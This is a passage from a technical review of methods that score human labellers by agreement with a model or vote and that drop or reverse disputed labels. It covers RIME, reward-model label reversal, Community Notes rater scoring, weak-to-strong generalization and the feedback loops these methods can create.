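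For a given move in a given situation, let h₊ be the number of times a labeller has marked it right and h₋ the number of times they have marked it wrong. Let P₁ be the probability that the move is the best one available and P₀ the probability that it isn't. The estimate is then

C = (P₁h₊ + P₀h₋) / (h₊ + h₋)

A verdict of "right" thus counts more in the labeller's favour the more likely the move is to be the best. The calculation starts with C at 0.5, where the verdicts carry no information, so P₁ initially comes from the agent's own policy. This P₁ is used to calculate a new value of C, which makes the verdicts informative and so changes P₁. The two estimates then continue to update each other.

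Suppose a labeller has marked a move right three times and wrong once. If the agent's policy gives the move a 90% chance of being the best, the first pass sets C at (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4, or 0.70. If the policy gives it a 10% chance, the same four verdicts produce a C of 0.30. Further passes widen the gap. When C is below 0.5, a labeller's approval counts against a move, so an agent that is confident and wrong would do the opposite of what a good labeller advised.

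The starting value of P₁ uses a policy learned from the game's points alone, which prevents much of this danger. The agent chooses its moves with a final policy, which multiplies this points-based policy by the labellers' advice. If the points-based policy favours a bad move, the agent loses points when it tries that move, and the policy changes regardless of what the labellers have said. Labellers affect which situations the agent encounters, but they can't affect the points it earns there. Yamagata and colleagues also average C over situations, giving more weight to those in which the agent has learned large values for its moves, so early guesses from an agent that has learned almost nothing count for little.

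They tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man with a five-by-five grid. The agent gained 500 points for winning and ten for each pellet, and lost 500 if a ghost caught it and one for each step. The eight simulated labellers had true consistencies between 0.2 and 0.9 and commented on about a fifth of the moves. All eight estimates converged on the true values, and the agent learned faster than one without labellers or one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for everyone. In separate runs with a single labeller, one who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to reverse the bad advice.

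This is good evidence that the method works when the points reflect what the labellers want. The simulation guaranteed that they did, because the simulated labellers' best moves came from an agent trained earlier on the same game. With real people, the error can be in the points rather than the labels. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers examine the reward as well as the labeller when the consistency estimate is low. They also propose estimating consistency separately for groups of situations, which could detect a person who is unreliable only in some of them.

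A chatbot trained on human preferences alone has no equivalent of the game's points, because its reward model learned from the labellers. If the reward model rates a false answer highly, the chatbot scores well by giving it. Scoring labellers against the reward model's predictions therefore compares their judgements with others from the same pool, and nothing outside that pool can show that the predictions are wrong.

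### Trust earned by siding with a weighted vote

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, addressed a similar problem in games where points are rare. They objected that an earlier method, which filtered advice by the agent's learned values, depends on frequent rewards from the environment. Their system uses no environmental reward. Instead, several people mark each move as good or bad, and the system combines their verdicts into a single reward for the agent.

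The agent's policy plays no part in judging these people. Each labeller has a trust level, which estimates the chance that they are right:

trust = (α + 1) / (α + β + 2)

Here α is the accumulated evidence for trusting the labeller and β is the evidence against. After every vote, the system adds to α for labellers on the winning side and to β for those on the losing side. The amount added is the difference between the two sides' estimated probabilities of being right, so a close vote changes little. The system therefore judges labellers against its own combined verdict, which its earlier trust levels have already influenced.

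Every labeller starts with a trust of 0.5. If two labellers call a move good and one calls it bad in the first vote, the system puts the probability of "good" at two-thirds, and the gap is one-third. Trust rises to 0.57 for the two and falls to 0.43 for the one, regardless of who was right. Early majorities therefore determine whose votes count later. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the labellers are better than chance, which makes early majorities right more often than not as long as labellers err independently.

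In the simulation, 50 labellers each answered about a tenth of 1,000 binary questions, and the combined method was more accurate than majority voting in nearly every setting where labellers differed in skill. The full system also asks people again about moves it has already judged, with a probability of one minus its confidence in the verdict. It therefore corrects low-confidence verdicts well but seldom revisits a wrong verdict that has high confidence.

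### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, scores people in this way in a working product. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe the core of the model that turns these ratings into a decision:

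rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for support that comes from only one side, so a note gets a high helpfulness value when people who usually disagree both rate it well. In the version that Alimohammadi and colleagues analysed, a note with a value of at least 0.4 counts as Helpful and appears under the post, while one below −0.05 counts as Not Helpful.

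The programme then judges the raters by these outcomes. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a copy from September 2025, a rater's score is

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of the rater's valid ratings and s is the number that matched the note's final status. The penalty term h counts notes that the person rated helpful although other raters overwhelmingly marked them as harassment or abuse. Someone with eight matches in 12 valid ratings scores 0.67, and a single such note would reduce that to −0.17.

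Ratings count in a second round of scoring only if the rater has a score of at least 0.66, ten ratings in total and at least one valid rating. Raters who have written notes must also pass two tests of how others received those notes. The programme thus fits a model to everyone's ratings, drops the raters who disagreed with the result too often and fits the model again. Dekel and Shamir proposed the same sequence in 2009.

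Community Notes, however, counts a rating as valid only if the note eventually reached a clear status, so raters aren't penalized for dissent on notes that stay undecided. The rating must also date from the note's first 48 hours and, for notes since May 2022, from before the note received its status. This prevents raters from copying a published outcome, but they can still try to guess it. Each rating also helps determine the status it is later compared with, so the comparison isn't independent of the rater. The viewpoint term protects against mistakes on one side of a political divide, but not against mistakes that people on both sides make.

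A related score, Rating Impact, gives people a reason to guess the eventual outcome, because ratings that match it raise the score and mismatches lower it. When Twitter (now X) introduced the score in 2022, it said that new contributors would start at zero and could write notes once they reached five. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters whose viewpoint placed them in the minority fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change. Among 1,202 people active before and after, the correlation between their ratings and what their viewpoint would predict fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

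They interpret this as raters conforming to what they expect the majority to say. The timing doesn't prove it, since Elon Musk bought the company in the month their comparison period begins. They did find a larger shift among established raters than among those who joined later, which makes it less likely that new arrivals explain the whole change. If they are right, scoring people by agreement affects the labels as well as their weights, because some of the people who would have corrected the model stop trying.

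### Estimating reliability inside the model

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how steady their ratings are after the model has accounted for leniency, the note and viewpoint. Someone who dissents consistently could then keep their influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) warn in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that steadiness can be misleading, because partisans are often predictable. If someone rates purely by viewpoint, the model accounts for almost all the variation in their ratings, so weights based on steadiness could favour a person who ignores quality.

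Goyal and colleagues instead multiply the note's helpfulness by a number for each rater, called quality sensitivity and written ρ. The existing model is the special case in which ρ is 1 for everyone. The new model estimates ρ together with its other parameters. A rater's ρ is high when their scores, adjusted for leniency and viewpoint, rise and fall with the estimated helpfulness of the notes, and near zero when the two are unrelated. Raters with a higher ρ then have more influence on those same helpfulness estimates. Because ρ can't be negative, a rater who consistently opposes the estimates loses influence, but the model never reverses their ratings as the Pac-Man agent would.

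On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the existing model to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes. Estimates of raters' sensitivity were also stable across two halves of the data. Neither result shows that the favoured raters are right, because the notes have no agreed true answers. Goyal and colleagues define efficiency by how quickly an estimate approaches the value it would reach with many more ratings. If raters tended to make the same mistake, that tendency would also be stable, and the estimates could converge on the mistake faster. In simulated data with known answers, however, ρ separated good raters from bad ones well.

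A developer could make the same change to a reward model. Where the usual formula for comparing two replies has the difference in score, d, the new one would have d multiplied by the labeller's sensitivity:

chance that the labeller prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρd))

A labeller with a ρ of 1 follows the usual formula, one with a higher ρ chooses the higher-scoring reply more consistently, and one with a ρ of 0 picks at random. Training would raise ρ for people whose choices the current scores predict well, and their comparisons would then tend to move the scores more. Huang and colleagues avoid this circularity by judging labellers against one another, which requires several votes on each comparison. With a single vote per comparison, the developer would rely on the reward model's scores to decide which labellers should influence those scores.

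## Discarding or reversing single labels the model disputes

A labeller's score is meaningful only if that person has given enough answers. A developer can also judge each label separately, and drop or reverse those that the learner's predictions strongly contradict. People who are often wrong about one kind of item then keep their influence over other items. However, this method can also drop or reverse correct labels that could have fixed the learner's mistakes.

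In the earlier example, two experts are each right on 95% of 1,000 items, and the learner is right on 800. If the developer drops every label that contradicts the learner, 770 of each expert's 1,000 labels remain. Of these, 760 are right, so label accuracy rises from 95% to 98.7%. But on the 200 items that the learner gets wrong, the only labels left are the ten on which the expert made the same mistake. If the developer reverses the disputed labels instead, all 1,000 match the learner's predictions, and label accuracy falls to 80%.

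### Why a high loss looks suspicious

Most methods of this kind use the loss on each label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A label given a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1, one given 50% has a loss of 0.7, and one given 10% has a loss of 2.3. These methods usually treat labels with a low loss as correct and those with a high loss as suspect.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) justifies the rule by citing earlier findings that neural networks learn general patterns before they fit the noise in their data. Like the spammers' labels in Khetan and colleagues' example, random mistakes follow no pattern, so their loss should still be high partway through training.

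This test misses mistakes that follow a pattern. If most labels on posts with the regional greeting are wrongly "harmful", those labels soon have a low loss, while the few correct ones have a high loss. Correct labels on items of a kind the model has rarely seen can also have a high loss. A high loss shows that a label doesn't fit what the model has learned so far, which is good evidence of a mistake only if mistakes are less regular than correct labels.

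### RIME's two thresholds

Cheng and colleagues developed RIME for training simulated robots. A labeller watches two short clips of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one. The reward model and the policy then learn from these choices as in RLHF. A clip's score is the sum of its steps' scores.

RIME measures how far each choice departs from the reward model's prediction with a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When the labeller has picked one clip outright, this is the same as the loss:

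divergence = −ln(probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice)

To find out where to set a threshold, Cheng and colleagues assumed that no correct label has a loss above some number ρ. The reward model then gives every correct choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the wrong one. A wrong label must therefore have a divergence of at least

−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

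If ρ is 0.2, correct labels have a divergence of 0.2 or less and wrong labels one of 1.7 or more, so any threshold in between separates them perfectly. But the two limits meet when ρ is about 0.69, where the reward model may give the correct choice only a 50% chance. The theorem can therefore separate right labels from wrong ones only by assuming that the reward model already predicts the true preference on every pair.

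In practice nobody knows which labels are correct. RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous update, including those it had reversed, so its earlier decisions influence the next threshold. The full formula is

lower threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + βs

where s is the standard deviation of the divergences and β falls from 3 to 1, which makes the filter more tolerant early in training. RIME trains on labels below this threshold as they stand. It reverses any label with a divergence above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, which means that the reward model gave the labeller's choice less than one chance in a thousand. Labels between the two thresholds play no part in that update. RIME keeps them and checks them again at the next one, so they can return if the reward model changes.

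The lower threshold settled at 0.97 in one task and 0.71 in another. At those values, RIME kept a label only if the reward model gave the labeller's choice at least about a 38% chance of being preferred in the first task, or 49% in the second, so in the second task it kept almost no label that contradicted the reward model. Suppose the reward model gives the worse of two clips a 95% chance of being preferred. RIME then leaves out a correct label, which has a divergence of 3.0, and trains on a label that repeats the reward model's mistake, which has a divergence of 0.05. If the reward model's confidence in the worse clip rises above 99.9%, RIME reverses the correct label.

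### How RIME performed

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated tasks. In the main tests, the labeller was a program that compared the clips' true rewards and then reversed its answer with a fixed probability. The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on, as labelling errors become more common and the number of labels stays the same. The first two rows give the total reward the robot earned in an episode, and the last two give its success rate.

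| Task and number of labels | RIME / PEBBLE, 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, 500 | 909 / 749 | 806 / 490 | 493 / 230 |
| Four-legged walker, 2,000 | 484 / 292 | 400 / 171 | 117 / 125 |
| Pressing a button, 10,000 | 99.9% / 93.1% | 92.2% / 21.6% | 38.8% / 17.8% |
| Hammering, 20,000 | 46.5% / 36.6% | 41.2% / 20.0% | 1.8% / 15.7% |

RIME's advantage is clearest at 20%. At 30% it did slightly worse than PEBBLE on the four-legged walker and much worse at hammering. These are averages of five runs, which varied widely, especially for hammering. Doubling the number of labels helped a great deal at 30%, raising RIME's score on the two-legged walker to 741 and its success rate on the button task to 80%, compared with 431 and 22% for PEBBLE.

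Cheng and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed. On the button task with 30% errors, the success rate was 25.8% with neither threshold, 35.1% with reversal alone, 51.4% with the lower threshold alone and 80% with both. All four versions kept RIME's warm start, a special initialisation of the reward model.

RIME performed worse when Cheng and colleagues replaced its moving lower threshold with a fixed one, whatever fixed value they tried. On the two-legged walker with 30% errors, RIME scored 98 with a fixed threshold of 0.5, while PEBBLE scored 431 without filtering. With the threshold at 0.5, RIME trusts a label only if the reward model already gives it at least a 61% chance. Cheng and colleagues attribute such failures to wrong selections that accumulate. Filtering can thus do more harm than the errors it is meant to remove, even when those errors are random.

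The method can also handle only a limited number of random errors. Cheng and colleagues concluded that RIME failed at a 40% error rate on a running task and at 45% on the two-legged walker, even with ten times as many labels.

None of these tests includes a shared error, because the program's mistakes were equally likely on every pair of clips. The reward model could not learn them as a pattern, so when it strongly disagreed with a label, that was good evidence that the label was wrong. One of the additional tests came closer to a systematic error by using a simulated labeller who paid more attention to the end of each clip. RIME outscored PEBBLE there too, by 952 to 763 on the two-legged walker. But the bias can't have been very damaging, since even PEBBLE did fairly well, and with only one labeller, RIME could not discard one person's correct labels in favour of another's mistakes.

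Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no background in robotics judge clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. The students gave 100 labels to each training run without knowing whether a clip came from RIME or PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of their choices contradicted a reward function designed by experts. RIME still did much better than PEBBLE, and its robot learned to do consecutive backflips.

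This is encouraging, because people's mistakes are seldom spread evenly, and RIME had failed on the running task with random errors at a similar rate. One possible explanation is that the students mostly disagreed with the experts' function on nearly equal pairs, where a wrong label does little damage. Some may also have had a different but reasonable idea of a good backflip. The study did not examine which clips the students got wrong or whether the reward model made the same mistakes. Each student's labels trained a separate model, so the study couldn't show what happens when some labellers share the model's error and others don't.

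Later work makes the decision about each label more gradual. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a method for language models that estimates the probability that each preference label is reversed. The estimate uses features such as the lengths of the two replies and the reward margin, which reflects how strongly the model favours one of them. The method alternates between updating this estimate and updating the language model, so a mistaken preference in the model can still count against a correct label.

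### Reversing preferences that ten reward models dispute

Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons was the subject of an influential early attempt to correct human preferences for chatbots. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each comparison they calculated the average lead of the reply that the labeller had chosen:

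preference strength = average over the ten models of (score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply)

A negative preference strength means that the models on average preferred the reply the labeller had rejected. This happened for about a quarter of the comparisons, even though the models had trained on those labels. Values near zero mark pairs whose replies are about equally good. In one such pair, with a preference strength of 0.0027, both replies just asked what kind of running programme the user wanted.

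To check these scores, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label comparisons held out from training. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 comparisons with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of a group near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. In about 84% of this last group, GPT-4 therefore agreed with the ten reward models rather than the labeller.

Wang and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on either of the two tenths with the lowest preference strength did worse than chance on the validation data, and reversing the labels in those tenths made them much better. The researchers took this as confirmation that the labels were wrong, but they had selected these comparisons because the labels contradicted the pattern in the rest of the data. A model trained on them would learn the opposite pattern whether or not the labels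 were wrong. A minority of labellers with consistent and reasonable preferences of their own would produce the same result.

Reward models trained without reversals scored higher on the original human labels than models trained with them. Wang and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the test labels contain the same kind of noise as the training labels. Models trained with reversals gave steadier results on labels from GPT-4 and on those where GPT-4 and the human agreed. Whether reversal helped therefore depends on whether GPT-4 or the labellers were right about the disputed pairs. In a comparison of the resulting chatbots, also judged by GPT-4, reversal brought a clear improvement on harmful prompts and a smaller one on ordinary requests.

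Averaging ten models reduces the effect of chance in training, but it can't remove a mistake that all ten learned from the same labels. GPT-4 did not learn from these labels, so its agreement is better evidence. But it is also a language model and may share some of the reward models' preferences.

### When the model knows more than the labeller

Training a model towards its own answers makes more sense if it knows things that its labellers do not. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) examined this with a small language model in the labeller's place. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new items and then trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by how far the larger model closed the gap between the weak model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers:

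gap recovered = (result with weak labels − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered half of the 30-point gap. Ordinary training on weak labels recovered some of the gap in nearly every test. But the strong model also agreed with the weak one more often than the weak one was right, so, by the agreement identity, they shared some errors.

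To reduce this copying, the researchers added a term to the training objective, called an auxiliary confidence loss. For questions with two answers, it is equivalent to replacing the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × strong model's own answer

The weak label is a probability between 0 and 1. The strong model's answer is rounded to 0 or 1, with the cut-off set so that half of each batch counts as 1. The weight on the strong model's answer, α, starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others. If the weak model gives "yes" a 90% chance and the largest strong model answers "no", the target for "yes" at full weight is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.23. Training then favours "no", so the label is in effect reversed even though it still contributes to the target.

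Across 22 language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest model supervised the largest. Agreement between the two models fell, mainly because the strong model copied fewer of the weak one's mistakes. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the strong model was small, and it reduced performance on some datasets. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a slight improvement for GPT-2 models, with α set to 0.2.

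The large gains are good evidence that a model can sometimes be right to overrule its labels. They depend on information from outside those labels, which the strong model had already learned from a vast amount of text. The game points played a similar role in Yamagata and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment. A reward model also starts from a pretrained language model, but that may help less with judging preferences. Reward models that the OpenAI researchers trained on weak labels in the ordinary way usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

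The experiment is weaker evidence about mistakes that people and models share. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges that a strong model may find human errors easier to imitate than a small model's, because it has read so much human writing. The strong model's own answer could then repeat the labellers' error, and the confidence loss would reinforce it. Some initial experiments found that the method could still help when the weak labels contained easily imitated errors.

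### What people find when they recheck disputed labels

The best evidence for questioning disputed labels comes from having people re-examine them. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* audits four datasets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. The researchers combined the predictions of four language models, none of which they had trained on these labels, on 160 items from each dataset. Two of the researchers then independently judged every disputed item, without seeing the original label or the models' answer, and discussed the cases where they disagreed.

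| Dataset | Items on which models and label disagreed | Items with a label error | Share of disputes in which the models were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column follows from the other two. Over all four datasets, the original label was right in slightly more than half of the disputes, so reversing every disputed label would have created more errors than it removed. But when the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong. A similar trend appeared in a set of 1,600 summaries, where crowd workers' ratings could be compared with experts' ratings.

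Dropping or reversing the labels that the models confidently disputed also improved training. A smaller model trained after these changes performed up to 4% better on the corrected test set, while making the same changes to randomly chosen labels brought no such benefit. The models were finding real mistakes, and a developer who ignored these disagreements would have trained on many wrong labels.

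Like the earlier study of argument classification, the audit cannot measure errors that the models share with the labellers, because the researchers accepted the original label whenever the models agreed with it. This left about 70% of the items unchecked. But one result suggests that a model trained on human labels learns the labellers' mistakes. DeBERTa-v3, trained on uncorrected labels, ranked second of nine models when tested against uncorrected labels and eighth against corrected ones. Its score fell from 0.84 to 0.80, while GPT-4's rose from 0.81 to 0.93. GPT-4 had helped to flag the items for correction, which favoured it, but this doesn't explain the fall in DeBERTa-v3's score as easily.

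### Comparing methods for cleaning preferences

Human preferences are harder to audit than factual labels because often no one can say which choice was correct. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) instead compared cleaning methods by the quality of the chatbots trained on the cleaned data. They applied 13 methods to four datasets, some labelled by people and others by language models. In the main test, they trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimisation, which tunes the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the chatbots' replies.

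The table shows the average scores for three ways of finding suspect labels. The first uses GPT-4o as the judge. The second follows Wang and colleagues and uses eight reward models trained on the dataset itself. The third uses a majority vote among six publicly available reward models.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
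| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Models trained on the dataset, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Models trained on the dataset, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority of public models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of public models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the labels that most of the public models disputed produced the highest score on every dataset. Reversing the same labels usually gave a lower score than leaving the data unchanged, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it halved the score. Using models trained on the dataset to choose which labels to reverse improved the score only on UltraFeedback, and by just 0.005.

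Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the public models had flagged and 50 that they had not. Many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, and the replies were generic or made up. Some of the flagged labels were correct. Reversing a label assumes that the other reply was better, which doesn't help when both are bad. In the factual audit, by contrast, if a label with two possible values is wrong, the other value is right. This may be why reversal worked better than removal there, at least for confident disagreements.

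Yeh and Li credit the majority vote's success to its use of several judges. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method based on Wang and colleagues also averages several models. The public models had learned from other data, so they could have detected mistakes in the dataset that models trained on it had learned to repeat. However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of this difference, and the majority vote did not always perform best. With a different training algorithm, for example, it reduced the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31.

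The benchmark provides little evidence about systematic error because its main measure is also a reward model. If reward models tend to share a preference for a certain style, removing the human choices that conflict with it would raise the score even if the replies had not improved. As a second measure, GPT-4o compared chatbots trained on cleaned data with chatbots trained on the original data. On two of the four datasets, the chatbots trained on data that GPT-4o itself had filtered won or tied less than half the time, so it did not simply favour its own cleaning. Yeh and Li also found substantial agreement between GPT-4o and people, but on only 50 examples from one dataset. They acknowledge that without known correct preferences they could not measure how many bad labels each method missed or how many good ones it removed, and they suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels.

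## How the feedback loop forms and when it corrects itself

A system that scores labellers by their agreement with the learner and then retrains the learner creates a feedback loop. The learner's predictions set the labellers' weights, the weights determine which labels prevail in training, and those labels shape the next predictions. This loop can preserve an error or correct it, even with the same labellers and the same scoring formula.

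### Retraining in the three-labeller example

In the example of two experts and a third labeller, the learner is wrong on 200 of 1,000 items, all of one kind, and the third labeller repeats its error on 90% of them. Suppose that when the learner is retrained, it adopts whichever answer prevails among the labels for each kind of item. This is a simplification, but a classifier that can't distinguish items within a kind would behave roughly this way.

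When the weights come from agreement, the third labeller outvotes both experts, so about 90% of the labels on the 200 items are wrong and the learner adopts the wrong answer again. On the other 800 items, 95% of the labels are right and it keeps the right answer, so its predictions are the same as before. The experts again score 0.77 and the third labeller 0.94, so the weights stay the same and every later round repeats this one. Collecting more items of the same kinds wouldn't help, because the three people would label them in the same proportions.

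With a plain majority vote, about 91% of the labels on the 200 items are right, and the error disappears after one round. If the developer then went back to scoring by agreement, each expert would score 0.95 and the third labeller 0.78, which are their true accuracies. The experts' combined weight would be 5.89 against the third labeller's 1.27, so the right answer would be as stable as the wrong one was.

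Adding another expert also breaks the loop, even when the weights are still based on agreement with the model. The three experts have a combined weight of 3.63 against the third labeller's 2.75, so they outvote that labeller whenever all three agree.

| Learner's first answer on the 200 items | Labellers | Votes count | Right labels on the 200 | Learner after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Two experts and the third labeller | By agreement | 10% | Wrong |
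| Wrong | Two experts and the third labeller | Equally | 91% | Right |
| Right | Two experts and the third labeller | By agreement | 91% | Right |
| Wrong | Three experts and the third labeller | By agreement | 87% | Right |

Whether the loop corrects itself depends on where the learner starts and on the mix of labellers. The error can survive even when most labellers are good. Someone who shares the learner's error in the way the third labeller does gets 2.3 times the weight of an expert, so two such people would outvote three experts and the error would remain. An unweighted majority vote among the same five people would correct it.

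The loop in this example preserves an error that already existed. A majority vote among the original three labellers would never have taught the model the wrong answer, so the error must have come from somewhere else, such as an earlier group of labellers or the model's pretraining text. A developer who starts from a majority vote, as Khetan and colleagues do, avoids the loop if most labels on each kind of item are right.

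With one label per item, correct labels may need more than a simple majority to correct the learner's error. In the earlier greeting example, Khetan and colleagues' method pushed the learner towards its original error when people from the region labelled half of the posts. With the same confusion matrices, people from the region would have to label about 64% of those posts before retraining favoured the right answer, whereas any share over half would be enough if labellers were not scored.

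The feedback loop also depends on how the learner turns labels into answers. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies models whose outputs become part of the data for later models. Retraining can make a model more useful but also amplify its biases. The paper's condition for stability is a form of calibration, which roughly means that a model's outputs keep the proportions of its training data. In its experiments, models that sampled their answers were often better calibrated and more stable.

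The three-labeller example shows why this could help. Suppose the learner gives each answer as often as it appears in the labels, instead of always giving the most common one. After the first round it is wrong on 90% of the 200 items rather than all of them, and makes scattered mistakes on the other 800. Each expert's score becomes 0.752 and the third labeller's becomes 0.888. The experts' combined weight is now 2.22, compared with the third labeller's 2.07, so they win the next vote and the error largely disappears. When the learner always chose the most common answer, it lost the few correct predictions that would have raised the experts' scores.

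### Whether more labels correct early mistakes

Ahadi and colleagues are more optimistic about mistaken scores, writing that "early estimation errors can be corrected as more labeled data become available". Their method, OLAS, uses estimates of labeller accuracy to decide who should label which item. They suggest updating these estimates as labels arrive, by comparing each person's answers with gold items or with the current model's predictions on held-out items.

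Scoring a labeller on more gold items brings the score closer to their true accuracy, because the random error averages out. If a labeller is correct 95% of the time, a score from 20 gold items will typically be off by about five percentage points, and a score from 2,000 by about half a point.

Random error also averages out when labellers are scored against the model's outputs, but each score then approaches the labeller's rate of agreement with the model. In the three-labeller example, that rate is higher for the third labeller than for the experts. With few items, an expert might occasionally score higher by luck, but this becomes less likely as labels accumulate, so more data makes the wrong ranking more certain. Keeping the scored items out of training prevents the model from memorising them, but it would make the same mistake on held-out items of that kind.

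The claim can still hold if the learner improves. For that to happen, the correct labels must prevail on the kinds of items it gets wrong, even though its errors have influenced the weights or assignments. The ranking will also be right if the learner is mostly correct and every labeller shares its errors to the same extent. Ahadi and colleagues point out that OLAS depends mainly on how labellers compare with one another, which makes it less sensitive to moderate noise in the estimates. But shared errors can reverse the ranking that the method relies on.

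OLAS doesn't weight labels, so a reversed ranking would have a different effect than in the example. It gets one label per item and sends the items the model is least sure about to the labellers with the highest estimated accuracy. If the model were unsure about posts with the regional greeting, OLAS would send them to the labeller who shares the model's error, and nobody else would see them. If the model were confidently wrong about these posts, any that OLAS selected would tend to go to labellers with lower estimated accuracy, including the experts, who could then correct the model. But OLAS prioritises uncertain items, so it might select few of these posts.

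None of the experiments tests self-correction. In most of them, Ahadi and colleagues gave OLAS fixed accuracies for simulated labellers. In an experiment with music clips that 44 crowd workers had labelled by genre, they estimated the workers' accuracy from 140 gold items. The mean estimate was 0.731, close to the true mean of 0.733. This supports the use of gold items, but the experiment did not test the version that uses model predictions.

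Ahadi and colleagues also acknowledge that an early, noisy estimate can influence who continues to get difficult work. They expect later evidence to limit this effect, and they suggest reserving part of the budget for items outside each labeller's usual range. Without a reserve like this, a person with a low score may rarely get the items that would show that the score is wrong.

### Scoring a vote against a result that includes it

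Labellers can also earn trust by agreeing with a weighted vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a system that matches products on shop receipts to price-index categories. The system has processed tens of millions of receipt lines a day in production, but all the published results come from synthetic data and simulated labellers.

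Labellers vote on whether a product belongs in a proposed category, and the side with the greater total weight wins. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. After each vote the system applies a simple rule:

- if the labeller sided with the winning answer, add 0.1, up to a maximum of 2
- if the labeller sided with the losing answer, subtract 0.1, down to a minimum of 0

If g is the share of votes on which a labeller sides with the winners, the labeller's weight changes on average by 0.1 × (2g − 1) per vote until it reaches a limit. At 60% agreement, the weight rises by 0.02 per vote and takes about 50 votes to go from 1 to 2, compared with about 11 votes at 95% agreement. After a few hundred votes both weights are near the maximum, so one can tell little more from a labeller's weight than whether they agree with the result more than half the time.

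Beskorovainyi simulated 12 labellers voting on 1,500 items. Five were experts with accuracies of 85% to 97%, five were mediocre at 58% to 72%, and two were adversarial at 35% to 50%. Each item received three, five or seven votes. The table gives the median final weights over 60 runs.

| Votes per item | Experts | Mediocre labellers | Adversarial labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
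| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The rule never distinguished experts from mediocre labellers, and with three votes per item it barely distinguished either group from people who were wrong more often than right. Beskorovainyi plausibly suggests that this second failure occurred because each vote made up a third of the result the system compared it with, and that result was wrong on a fifth of the items.

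A short calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a labeller who is right 40% of the time votes alongside two others who are each right 75% of the time, close to the average for the rest of the simulated group. All three have equal weights and err independently. The other two disagree with each other on 37.5% of items, where the 40% labeller casts the deciding vote and so always agrees with the result. Adding the cases in which the other two agree brings this labeller's agreement rate to 64%, so the weight rises. With five votes the rate is 54% and the weight still rises, but with seven it is 49% and the weight falls. If the system instead compared the labeller with the majority of the other voters, skipping ties, the rate would be about 41% or 42% in all three cases, and the weight would fall.

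Because the weights ended up so similar, the weighted vote was little better than a plain majority. The two were equally accurate with three votes, less than a point apart with five and about two points apart with seven. Dawid-Skene, the classic EM method for comparing labellers with one another, beat the weighted vote by 3.9 to 7.0 points. With three votes per item, the best type of classifier reached an F1 of 0.956 when trained on labels from either kind of vote and 0.973 when trained on labels from Dawid-Skene.

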